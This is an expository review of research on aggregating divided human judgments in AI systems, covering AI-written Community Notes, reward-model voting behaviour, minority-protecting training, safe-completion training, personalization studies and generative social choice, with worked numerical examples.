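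Li and Bakker compared human notes more directly with those of an AI writer they built. From November 2025 to January 2026, it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to include sources from the left, centre and right. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. People had written 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts. The study covers 108,169 ratings that 42,521 people gave to the two sets of notes.

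The researchers divided raters into left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning groups by their position on the viewpoint line. The middle columns of the table show the percentage of each note's ratings that were "helpful", averaged across notes. The last column comes from a statistical model of individual ratings, which adjusts for each rater's strictness and for differences between notes. In that model, "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

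| Raters | AI notes | Human notes | Adjusted AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.012 |

In the raw averages, AI notes lead human notes by at least five points in every group, so they have group-average dominance. After the adjustment, the lead among raters on the right almost disappears, and given the margins of error it could be zero. The two measures differ partly because the raw averages give a note with three ratings as much weight as a note with three hundred.

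Li and Bakker's main model treats viewpoint as continuous. For a rater at position *x*, it estimates the AI's advantage as

0.104 − 0.087*x* − 0.190*x*²

The advantage is 0.104 for a rater exactly in the centre and peaks at 0.114 slightly to the left, near *x* = −0.23. It falls to 0.061 at *x* = 0.3 and reaches zero near *x* = 0.55 on the right and *x* = −1.0 on the left. Beyond those points, the model predicts people prefer the human notes. At *x* = 0.8, the expected rating is 0.57 for an AI note and 0.66 for a human one.

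The crossing point on the right is uncertain, because the model forces the results into a smooth curve and Li and Bakker's two alternative versions put it near 0.38 and 0.42. But in all three versions, the ratings of AI notes depend more on viewpoint than those of human notes. The AI notes were more popular on average because they did very well with moderates and the left, but they did less than human notes to close the gap between the centre and the right.

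The choice of sources may be one reason. The AI cited Reuters, the BBC, CNN and the fact-checking site Snopes several times as often as people did, while people more often linked to posts on X. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favour one side. Li and Bakker didn't test whether right-leaning raters objected to particular outlets, so this is a guess.

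### Why the AI's notes became helpful less often

The AI's notes had higher average ratings, but 13.1% of them reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Much of this gap comes from timing. An AI writer can see a post only after enough users have flagged it, whereas people can write a note at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the penalty on intercepts lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

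The rates were nearly equal among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post (21.6% for the AI and 22.8% for people) and among notes with at least 30 ratings (27.9% and 27.0%). Over the whole study, 1.1% of the AI's notes received the status *not helpful*, against 4.1% of people's. So people on both sides rejected a smaller share of the AI's notes, but there is no clear evidence that they approved a larger share.

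Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, so that the same people judged all of that post's notes. The AI's notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. With the platform's own scores, the AI's note scored higher in 52% of pairs of notes on the same post, but in only 46% if every post counts equally.

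None of these averages shows whether one note is better for everyone. The closest evidence is 21,978 comparisons by 10,345 people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. They rated the two notes equally in 71.0% of comparisons, the AI note higher in 15.8%, and the human note higher in 13.2%. Because there were only three possible ratings, a tie may hide a mild preference.

If five such raters judged independently, the AI's note would dominate the human one 31% of the time, and the human note would dominate 24% of the time. All five would rate the notes equally in 18% of cases, and in the remaining 26% each note would have at least one rater who preferred it. All five would rate the AI's note higher only about once in 10,000 cases. With 20 raters, the chance that each note has at least one rater who prefers it rises to about 91%. These figures are rough because real raters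 share viewpoints and influence each other's reading of a post, but they show that someone will often prefer the less popular note.

### Better texts or safer subjects

A system that rewards broad approval could succeed by finding better wording for difficult subjects or by avoiding them. *Bridging Systems* (2023) warns that rewarding approval from diverse groups may encourage shallow content, such as cat memes. Community Notes avoids that particular problem because each note must respond to a post, but writers can still choose posts on which agreement is easy.

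The Community Writer does so deliberately. Before it drafts anything, a filter predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note. In June 2026, the filter kept only 17% of posts in the largest list that X supplies to AI writers. The full list included 73.4% of the posts on which a human note became helpful, and the filtered list included 55.8%. The filter thus discarded nearly a quarter of the listed posts on which people had agreed. Some of its choices depend more on a post's visibility than on how controversial it is, since a post that few people see can't attract ten ratings. Still, the AI's success rate partly reflects its choice of posts.

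Some subjects divide raters more than others. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) finds that notes on immigration are the most polarised of ten topics along the main viewpoint axis. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that polarising posts appear less likely to receive notes that people on both sides accept. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers think the algorithm can't moderate the most polarised content, perhaps by design.

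Notes on Covid vaccines pose another problem because raters disagree about them along two separate lines. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that a model with only one viewpoint line can't represent both. Suppose that vaccine supporters make up the same share of the left and the right, and that 90% of supporters but only 20% of sceptics find a note helpful. If 80% of raters are supporters, 76% of each political side finds it helpful. With the same overall mean as before, the note scores about 0.56 and appears to have support across viewpoints because left and right agree, although most sceptics reject it. If half the raters are sceptics, approval drops to 55% and the score to about 0.35, so X hides the note.

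The best evidence that wording also matters comes from comparing notes on the same subject. When Li and Bakker looked only at posts with both AI and human notes, the AI's advantage among centrist raters was 0.096, almost the same as in the full sample. Raters called the AI's notes argumentative or biased less often (15% against 22% of critical ratings) and praised their sources more often, both improvements that people with different politics can value.

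The advantage also extended to controversial subjects. Among centrist raters, it was 0.138 on social and cultural issues such as abortion and guns, and 0.113 on politics and elections. It was largest on health, at 0.170, and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, at 0.145. On AI-generated images and videos, which the writer had no special tools to detect, it was only 0.031 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li and Bakker suggest that the writer does best where authoritative sources are plentiful. However, the figures for individual topics are imprecise and don't show how people at the political extremes reacted.

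Comparing two versions of Li and Bakker's model suggests that about half the variation in how well people received the notes came from the post and half from differences between notes on the same post. One version lets every note have its own level of popularity, while the other gives all notes on the same post a common level. This rough estimate probably overstates the post's share in the study, because many posts had only one note. But the AI had already skipped posts it classified as harmless or too hard to check, so a post's subject may matter more across the whole platform.

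A system called Supernotes tries to improve the text without changing the subject by using a language model to merge several notes that people have proposed for the same post. If one note has the best source and another the fairest wording, the merged note can have both. Li and Bakker list it among studies in which AI notes matched human ones and sometimes beat them. But its developers tested it on recruited participants, not on X, where raters choose what to read and verdicts depend on timing.

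Better wording helps least when people disagree about whether a post needs correcting. Critics of the AI's notes called them unnecessary in 37% of ratings, compared with 26% for human notes, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Some of these complaints would disappear if the AI learned to recognise jokes, but that wouldn't help with a political claim that one side considers a serious falsehood and the other a harmless exaggeration, because adding even a neutral and accurate note implies that the claim needs one.

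In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) share the worry that seeking broad approval makes texts bland. They also warn that an AI might learn to sound neutral and well sourced while being wrong. They propose rewarding novelty as well as predicted approval, and leaving every verdict to human raters. Raters can reject a bland note, but they can catch a persuasive error only if they check the sources.

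## Training one model on conflicting ratings

Community Notes chooses among finished texts, one post at a time. Training has a wider effect, because developers use a set of ratings to adjust the model that will write every later answer. If one answer is better for everybody, training should make the model more likely to give it. When no answer is better for everybody, training still favors some answers over others, which goes against some people's preferences.

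### How standard training counts votes

The standard method fits a reward model to pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Halpern and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which the developer knows, for every pair of answers, what share of people prefer each one, and the reward model can give each answer any score. The fitted scores then rank the answers by *Borda score*, the average share of people who prefer an answer to another in the pool.

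The main step of the proof is short. Training adjusts the score *r*(*y*) of an answer *y* until no small change would improve the fit. At that point,

average over *z* of 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))) = average over *z* of the share who prefer *y* to *z*

where *z* runs over all the answers in the pool. (An answer's contest with itself counts as half a win on both sides.) The left side is the win rate that the scores predict for *y*, and the right side is its actual win rate, the Borda score. If we replace *r*(*y*) on the left with a larger number, the left side rises. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher *r*.

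Suppose 100 people judge three answers about school vouchers, and 55 of them support vouchers.

| Answer | 55 supporters | 45 opponents | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A case for vouchers | 1st | 3rd | 55% | 0 |
| Both sides' arguments | 2nd | 1st | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| A vague paragraph | 3rd | 2nd | 22.5% | −0.99 |

Everybody prefers the balanced answer to the vague one, and the balanced answer scores higher. In this idealised case, an answer that everyone prefers to another will always score higher than it. If everyone prefers *y* to *z*, then anyone who ranks *z* above some third answer also ranks *y* above it, so *y* does at least as well as *z* against every other answer and beats *z* directly.

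Neither of the other two answers dominates the other, and here the method favours the more broadly acceptable one. A majority prefers the case for vouchers to the balanced answer, but the fitted scores predict that 63% would choose the balanced answer. It scores higher because nobody ranks it last, while 45 people rank the case for vouchers last. Halpern and colleagues repeat the classic complaint that such a rule can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that people love or hate.

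The method doesn't always find a compromise, though. When half the population ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X, all three get the same score, although Y is the obvious compromise.

The ranking also depends on choices that have little to do with what people want. Many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The case for vouchers would then come first, because it wins both of its comparisons by 55 to 45. That answer would also come first if the pool contained eight close paraphrases of it, because it ties with each paraphrase while the balanced answer loses to each by 45 to 55. Language models produce paraphrases easily. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that have many near-copies.

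Training the language model on these scores can then magnify small differences. In the idealised case, the trained model gives answer *y* with a probability proportional to

(its starting probability) × e^(β*r*(*y*))

where β sets how hard the developer pushes. At β = 1, the gap of 0.53 multiplies the odds of the balanced answer against the case for vouchers by 1.7. At β = 10, it multiplies them by about 200. A fairly even division of opinion can thus produce a model that almost always gives the same answer.

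### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it calculates every score from features of the text, using the same parameters for all answers. This means it can't set each answer's score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They showed that the best-fitting weights can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

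This can happen with just four answers and two features, practical advice and sympathy. Suppose a user has lost their job, and five annotators compare four answers. Four of the annotators want as much practical advice as possible, and the fifth wants as much sympathy as possible.

| Reply | Words of advice | Words of sympathy | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0 | 50 | −0.86 |
| K | 10 | 10 | 0.08 |
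| L | 11 | 15 | 0.02 |
| M | 50 | 0 | 1.27 |

L has more advice and more sympathy than K, so all five annotators prefer it. They split four to one on each of the other five pairs. The Bradley–Terry fit adds 0.253 for every ten words of advice and subtracts 0.171 for every ten words of sympathy, so it scores L slightly below K.

The model learns the wrong weights because, in the five disputed pairs, the answer with more sympathy always has less advice. The majority chooses the answer with more advice, so penalizing sympathy helps predict their choices. K and L differ by only a few words, so ranking them wrongly adds little to the training loss. A model that counted only advice would have correctly ranked L above K and agreed with the majority on every other pair. Training didn't produce that model because it fits how large each majority is, as well as which answer the majority prefers.

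Disagreement between raters makes the problem worse. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains that each side's ratings penalise large score gaps in the other side's favour. This keeps the model's weights small, much as a fixed limit would. The limited weight goes to common comparisons and to those where the answers differ a lot, so a unanimous preference about a small difference may get none.

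Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that can include powers and products of the features up to any fixed degree. Their construction needs four answers for a plain weighted sum, eight if squares are allowed and 112 for powers up to ten. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and conjecture that it extends to larger ones, including the transformers behind current language models.

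Better data can help. For weighted sums, unanimity provably returns if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all differences have the same size. In the example, pairs where one reply has more advice and more sympathy would then be as common as pairs where one reply has more advice and the other has more sympathy. Covering every direction evenly isn't enough if the differences vary in size. Real datasets don't meet either condition by default, but a developer can rescale the differences and give rare kinds of comparison more weight.

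Hollender and Kraiczy intend their "voters" to be principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, partly because a large group of people will rarely agree unanimously. Their proof also applies to people, since it uses only the rankings. Much of the research described as finding "Pareto" improvements concerns scores for such principles, but its results often don't transfer to people as directly.

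These theorems show that a reversal can happen but not how often it does. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, fitted weighted sums to rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, in which five people had each ranked four statements written by a model. They repeatedly sampled 500 of these small elections and described each statement with 768 features. (They also note that the original proof by Ge and colleagues contains a wrong value, which can be corrected.)

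| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry fit | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Fit that penalises such reversals directly | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The standard fit reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences, so in this test it usually found the answer that everyone preferred. It did much worse when a majority disagreed with a minority. These figures appear to describe rankings used in the fitting, and errors on new statements could be more common. The test also held the features fixed, while large reward models usually learn their own.

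In the paper's analysis, the standard fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences, 22.7% of the other majority preferences, and 17.5% overall. These rates imply that the five people were unanimous about a quarter of the time. If their tastes had been independent, they would have been unanimous 6.25% of the time.

### Reward models on divided pairs

A reward model that can't find a dominating answer might at least give the two answers similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained reward models on each dataset and measured the gaps between predicted scores on 500 unseen pairs.

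One of these models predicted HelpSteer2's ratings on the scale from 1 to 5. The average gap between its predicted ratings for the two answers in a pair was 1.57 when no annotator opposed the majority's choice, 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 when annotators had significant preferences for opposite answers. The gap on these most divided pairs was about 85% as large as on the agreed ones. When most annotators had called a tie, the gap was 0.86, so the model scored pairs with serious conflict more like agreed pairs than like ties.

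The researchers had trained this model on combined ratings. Training on each annotator's rating separately narrowed all the gaps, to 0.68 on agreed pairs and 0.34 on ties, but the models still didn't distinguish divided pairs from the rest. Larger models also had trouble with ties. Skywork-Reward, a publicly available reward model, gave its favoured answer an 84% chance of winning on MultiPref's agreed pairs and still 76% when most annotators had called a tie.

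A decisive score can be right about the average. But as with a win rate, the same gap can occur when everyone mildly prefers one answer or when a majority outvotes people who prefer the other, and a developer can't tell which from a single number.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict a distribution of ratings for each answer, so that the spread shows where people are likely to disagree. On a standard measure of how well a model separates pairs of answers that divide raters from pairs they agree on, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect, the new models scored 0.16 higher than ordinary ones. A developer could use a prediction of disagreement to have the model ask a clarifying question, or to collect a better draft, but the prediction doesn't by itself supply an answer that both sides prefer.

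### Protecting the people who lose out

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated who gains and who loses from pooled training. They described every answer by 15 features and fitted a separate set of preferences to each of 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. They then calculated how well different training rules would serve each person, compared with choosing between the two answers by coin toss.

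Pooled training and a rule that maximised the group's total utility both left some of these simulated people worse off than the coin toss. The researchers then maximised the total while guaranteeing each person a minimum result. Setting that minimum at the coin-toss level meant that no one did worse on average than chance, but it lowered the group's mean. Most of that drop came from a few people whose preferences conflicted with almost everyone else's.

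Such a floor nearly requires dominance over the baseline, but it applies only to the average over prompts, which can hide many losses on individual questions. The floor is also low, since a useful model should do far better than a coin toss. The 2,387 people never saw the results, which the researchers calculated from a simplified model of each person's taste.

According to the same paper, if a model trained on pooled ratings from people who disagree chooses between two answers with the probabilities that its fitted scores predict, everyone does as well on average as if the model had picked a random annotator for each question and followed that person's choice. A minority then gets its way some of the time, roughly in proportion to its size. This proportionality is lost if a developer pushes the model hard towards the highest scores.

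*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), an earlier attempt to protect minorities, uses the minimum as its welfare function. It learns several reward functions for people with different preferences and trains the language model to raise the lowest resulting score. The table compares this method with ordinary training on pooled data from two groups in two experiments. The figures are percentages of comparisons won. Group B's results fall as the ratio grows, which suggests that the first number in each ratio is group A's share of the data.

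| Training | First experiment, A | First experiment, B | Second experiment, A | Second experiment, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 |

In six of the eight comparisons, MaxMin had a higher win rate than pooled training in both groups. In the other two, where the ratio was 2:1, the larger group (A) did slightly worse than under pooling, by 0.3 and 1.1 points, and the smaller group (B) did much better, by 16 and 4.3 points.

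Maximizing the minimum worked better here than in Bakker and colleagues' consensus experiments, perhaps because MaxMin-RLHF changes the model that writes the answers instead of choosing among similar drafts. But GPT-4, rather than people, judged the answers, so the result is evidence of group-average dominance for two kinds of preference as an AI judge applied them.

Developers can also keep the disagreement in the training data. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings of 1,761 answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They made five versions of the toxicity ratings. One kept every rating, and the others used the majority's rating, the average, the first rater's rating or only the answers on which all raters agreed. They then trained seven language models on each version.

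Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using only the majority's rating. Keeping the full five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than converting the ratings to yes or no. Part of the 53% difference may come from having more data, since keeping every rating gave 5,475 ratings, about three per answer, while a majority vote leaves one per answer.

The outcome is again a score, this time GPT-4o-mini's rating of how toxic the new answers were, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The participants did not compare the new answers with the old ones, and they had already disagreed about toxicity, with men rating the same answers 18% less toxic than women did. If toxicity falls because the model avoids harsh words, some people will see a clear improvement and others will see a model that has become too cautious. Models trained on ratings from liberal, white or female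 participants also scored 3 to 5 percentage points better on emotional awareness or toxicity than models trained on ratings from conservative, Black or male participants. An AI judge gave those scores, so they don't show that the conservative, Black or male participants would prefer the models trained on the other groups' ratings.

### Trading off scores instead of people

In *multi-objective alignment*, developers train a model on several scores at once. The "Pareto front" in this work is the Pareto frontier with scores in place of people. A recent example is *Pareto-lenient consensus*, from *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026). The "preferences" in that paper are reward models' scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

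During training, the software estimates whether each new piece of text makes each score better or worse than expected. Adding up these estimates can stall training when a gain on one score cancels a loss on another. Some earlier methods accept only changes that help every score, which can also leave the model stuck. Pareto-lenient consensus gives a loss on one score less weight whenever the others gain. With two scores and a setting that worked well in the tests, a gain of 0.1 in helpfulness reduces the weight of a loss in harmlessness to 24%, and a gain of 0.5 reduces it almost to zero. By accepting temporary losses, the method aims to reach a point where both scores are higher.

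An AI judge gave the resulting answers from an 8-billion-parameter model average scores of 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness. An older method, which looks for changes that improve every score together, averaged 5.18 and 8.87. Requiring every step to improve both scores thus led to lower averages on both. But the scores of individual answers varied by about two points either way, so the older method must have produced the better answer to many prompts.

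The new method also lost some comparisons. The researchers trained other models on one score at a time. According to the reward models, the most harmless of these averaged 1.12 for harmlessness, compared with 0.18 for Pareto-lenient consensus. The AI judge, however, rated Pareto-lenient consensus as the more harmless of the two, at 9.28 to 8.71.

If each score belonged to a person, discounting a loss whenever the other scores gain would mean discounting a minority's objection whenever the majority is pleased enough. That may be acceptable as a temporary step, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the person's loss will be made up later.

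Some researchers connect the scores to people by treating each user as a set of weights on those scores. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train one model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and concentrate training on the weightings where it currently performs worst. Users in this framework can differ in how much they care about a score, but none can want it to be lower.

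If that is true of everyone, an improvement on every score is an improvement for every user. Some apparent conflicts also disappear. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, and another scores 8 for both. Neither is better on both scores, but the second is better for everyone if each person gives harmlessness less than 75% of the weight.

The assumption holds reasonably well for qualities people agree on but fails for contested ones. A single score for harmlessness, for example, may hide a dispute about what counts as harm. The training methods could still work with people's judgments, for instance by using one reward model per group instead of one per quality, but their published results don't show how often all the groups would gain.

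### Replacing refusals with more useful answers

In August 2025, OpenAI changed how its models answer risky requests. Earlier training had taught models to judge whether a request was harmful and then either comply or refuse. This works badly for requests with both innocent and dangerous uses, because the wording often doesn't reveal the user's intention. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that scores the answer instead. Training penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards help, including indirect help such as a safer alternative or an explanation without usable instructions.

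OpenAI tested the method in controlled experiments and compared GPT-5, which was trained with it, to o3, an older model that was trained to refuse. Safety improved on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, the remaining failures were less severe, and answers were substantially more helpful. Human and automated evaluations both favoured the new answers. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that the training method caused the improvements.

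OpenAI's result is an average improvement in two scores, safety and helpfulness, but a similar improvement might be possible for people. In the MultiPref example about physically disciplining a pet, one answer rejected the idea and the other offered methods. A third answer could decline to describe physical punishment and explain how to stop the behaviour with rewards and routine. Compared with the first answer, it would be no worse for someone who objects to hurting animals and much better for an owner with a badly behaved dog, so it would dominate the first answer for these two people.

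The safer answer probably wouldn't dominate the answer that offered methods. An owner who had already decided on physical discipline might still prefer the answer with methods, and no wording of the safer answer would give them what they asked for.

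## One shared answer compared with tailored or multiple answers

An assistant that talks to one user at a time doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. It can give a hurried reader one sentence about necklaces and a thorough reader a buying guide. The gain from tailoring measures the conflict between readers more directly than counting disagreements does, because tailoring would gain nothing if one answer were best for everyone.

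### The gap between shared and tailored answers

The gap is people's average satisfaction when each gets their own best answer, minus their average satisfaction with the best single answer. In the necklace example, readers 1 and 3 give the buying guide (C) a 5 and reader 2 gives the blunt sentence (D) a 5, so tailoring gives an average of 5. The best shared answer, B, averages 13/3, which leaves a gap of two thirds of a point. If the developer also has answer E, which the readers rate 5, 4 and 5, the best shared average rises to 14/3 and the gap falls to one third of a point, so half of the original gap came from poor drafting.

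Measuring the gap, like any comparison of means, assumes that one person's point equals another's. Rating errors also inflate the gap. Suppose three people find four answers equally good, but their ratings vary at random with a standard deviation of one point. On average, each person's highest rating will be about 1.0 point too high, while the highest *average* rating will be only about 0.6 too high. The data would then show a gap of about 0.4 points even though the three people have identical tastes.

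Researchers can avoid this error by learning people's tastes from one set of ratings and testing tailored answers on another. But this test measures only the part of the gap that the system has learned to close. A small gain may mean that people want similar things, or that the system hasn't yet learned how they differ.

### Personalized models and real people

The largest such test used participants from PRISM, the 2024 dataset of people's ratings of AI answers. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of them, from 52 countries, to try four models two years after their original ratings. The first was a generic Llama model. The researchers trained the second on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings plus a short learned code for each user. The fourth was a generic model with a description of the user in its prompt.

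Participants typed a request, saw four anonymous replies and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They did this four times, on topics that included a controversial issue and their own emotional wellbeing.

| Model | Share of first replies chosen as favourite | Conversation rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
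| Tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Generic, with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training produced three quarters of the improvement in ratings, and individual tuning added only 1.46 points out of 100. When participants compared the two tuned models' first replies, they chose the individually tuned model's 53% of the time. After the full conversations, the two models' rankings did not reliably differ.

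Part of the explanation may be a lack of data, since PRISM holds only about 46 ratings per person. The pooled model's answers were also partly tailored, because every participant typed their own request and, as Kirk and colleagues point out, a model can learn which preferences usually go with which kinds of request. The experiment therefore compares a shared *model* with individual ones, and probably understates what people would lose if they all had to share one *text*.

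Including the description in the prompt made the replies worse, mostly because they were shorter. The researchers used small models and simple prompts, so the result may not hold for the best current systems. Still, the result shows that a badly tailored answer can be worse than a generic one.

Other studies measure how well a reward model predicts a particular person's choices. In *PEBS* (2026), a model trained on the pooled choices of 1,113 PRISM users predicted 64% of the choices of 278 other users. Using a separate reward model for each person can't raise this figure to 100%, because people are inconsistent. If people repeat a choice only 68% of the time, as in the small test described earlier, even a perfect model of their stable tastes would predict at most about 80% of their choices.

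Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, measured how much a person's own answers help predict their other choices. Twenty people compared the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens. When the researchers treated each person in turn as a newcomer, the other 19 people's judgments predicted 61.12% of the newcomer's choices. Adding the newcomer's own answers to eight comparisons raised this by less than one percentage point, to 62.05%.

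The gain was small even though the 20 people's tastes differed. Any two of them agreed on only 62% of pairs, and the majority's choice matched about 70% of individual judgments. A better shared model could therefore gain up to nine points, but the remaining 30% of judgments reflect personal taste and inconsistency. Some of that taste was clearly stable. Thirteen participants explained their choices on pairs that had split the group almost evenly, and how much each person stressed readability over visual polish was very similar in two separate sets of requests (a correlation of 0.92). Eight comparisons are probably too few to learn such tastes well.

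The same researchers then generated new screens for 12 more people. For each request, their system used the person's eight answers to pick one of 16 candidates, and its picks won 60% of comparisons with the other methods' screens. An AI judge that picked from the same 16 using the person's written description of their tastes won 51%, and a single screen generated without any information about the user won 41%. The study didn't test picking from the 16 using everyone's pooled preferences, so some of the gain may come from knowing what people in general like.

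Smaller studies point the same way. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 34 people compared replies from an assistant that offers help unprompted, and more often preferred the personalized ones. It matters that the users judged the replies themselves, because *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) finds that trained annotators agree only moderately about how good a personalized reply is, and that reward models' scores have a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings.

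### Simulated users

Tests with simulated users often report larger gains. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) raised prediction accuracy from 83.2% with a pooled reward model to 88.7% with a personalized one. Average accuracy rose for both groups, from 56.7% to 75.0% for users with unusual preferences and from 87.9% to 91.1% for the majority. But the simulated users came from a benchmark called Personal-LLM, whose creators built each one by giving different weights to existing reward models, so the amount of conflict between users' preferences reflects the benchmark's design. Simulated users also don't get tired or change their minds, which makes them easier to predict than people.

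Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants. But they picked the real person's favourite in only 32% of trials, compared with 25% for random guessing. That rose to 40% when they judged the person's actual conversations. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users can therefore show which model is most popular without showing who would prefer a different one, and the gap depends on those individual differences.

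### A short list of statements

Developers can also offer a few answers instead of one for everyone or one for each person. Two are enough in the necklace example, because if the readers can choose between C and D, each gets a 5 and the gap disappears.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to public opinion. Its method uses a language model to write a short list of statements that represents a population, with a guarantee for every sufficiently large group. Suppose 100 people share five statements, and each statement represents 20 people. Whenever 20 people would all rate the same statement 5 or higher, even one that nobody has written yet, the method must assign at least one of them a statement which that person rates 5 or higher. The same holds for every other rating.

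The method does this in rounds. In each round, it finds the statement with the highest 20th-best rating, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search with everyone else. When the first member of a like-minded group receives a statement, all 20 members were still waiting at the start of that round, so the method could have chosen the statement that they all rate at least 5. Whatever it chose must therefore have a 20th-best rating of at least 5, so that first member rates it 5 or higher.

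The guarantee does not ensure that every large group gets a statement it endorses, because the other 19 members may each get something they like less. Fish and colleagues show that it is sometimes impossible to satisfy a stronger rule, under which the members of such a group could never all prefer another statement to their own. The guarantee also assumes perfect knowledge of people's ratings, but in practice GPT-4o predicted them with an average error of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6.

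In August 2024 the researchers surveyed 100 Americans about abortion and produced five statements. They then asked another 100 people how well each statement captured their view, and matched 20 people to each. On average, people rated their matched statement 5.31 out of 6. Of the 100, 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". Together, the five statements came close to universal acceptance, which would be hard to achieve with a single statement on abortion.

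The average rating of all the statements people saw was 2.74, but the difference between 5.31 and 2.74 overstates the benefit of offering several statements instead of one, because the best shared statement would have scored above the average. The researchers also used the same ratings to match people with statements and to report the results, so rating errors make 5.31 somewhat too high. The elaborate method added little beyond the benefit of offering a list. When the researchers simply gave GPT-4o all the survey responses and asked for five statements, the average was 5.15.

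The trial tested only lists of five statements, so it can't show how satisfaction changes with the length of the list. Three of the five statements expressed nearly the same support for legal abortion, one opposed it in most cases, and one took a middle position. People rated the three similar statements about the same, so a list with only one of them might have pleased readers almost as well. The repetition is meant to show how common each view is.

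Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. In a 160-word list for 80 people, a group of 20 is entitled to 40 words. They tested the method on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions from an earlier Polis consultation in Bowling Green. The lists scored between 3.4 and 3.9 out of 6. Lists of five statements with no length limit scored 2.8 to 3.2, though they were two to three times as long. GPT-4o gave these scores, so it is unknown whether real readers would also prefer the shorter lists.

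### Several views in one answer, or a question first

A list works well when readers can go straight to the statement they want. Fish and colleagues give an example with two people, each of whom has a specific statement worth 3 to them and 0 to the other. A compromise statement is worth 2 to both. Offering both specific statements gives each person a value of 3, but if the two must share one statement, the compromise is fairer.

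One answer that contains both views falls between these cases. Suppose each person gets 3 points from their own half but loses something for reading past the other half. If the loss is less than one point, both people prefer the combined answer to the compromise. Clear headings can keep the loss small. The loss is larger for someone who wants a very short answer, and larger still for someone who objects to the other view appearing at all, like the participant who saw only one side to school vouchers.

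Presenting several views can also mislead. Boehmer and colleagues imagine nine people who hold one opinion and a tenth who holds the opposite. Giving both opinions the same space would hide how unequal their support is. An answer can avoid this by stating how common each view is or how strong the evidence for it is, though this takes a few more words.

The PRISM-X conversations suggest that vagueness does more harm than hedging. An AI grader scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. After adjusting for length, each extra point for specificity was associated with a conversation rating 4.9 points higher. Whether a reply took a clear position or hedged made no detectable difference. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply also raised its odds of being the favourite by 57%. But these replies averaged only about 300 characters, so the result is weak evidence about answers long enough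 to cover five views. Some participants may well have preferred the shortest reply.

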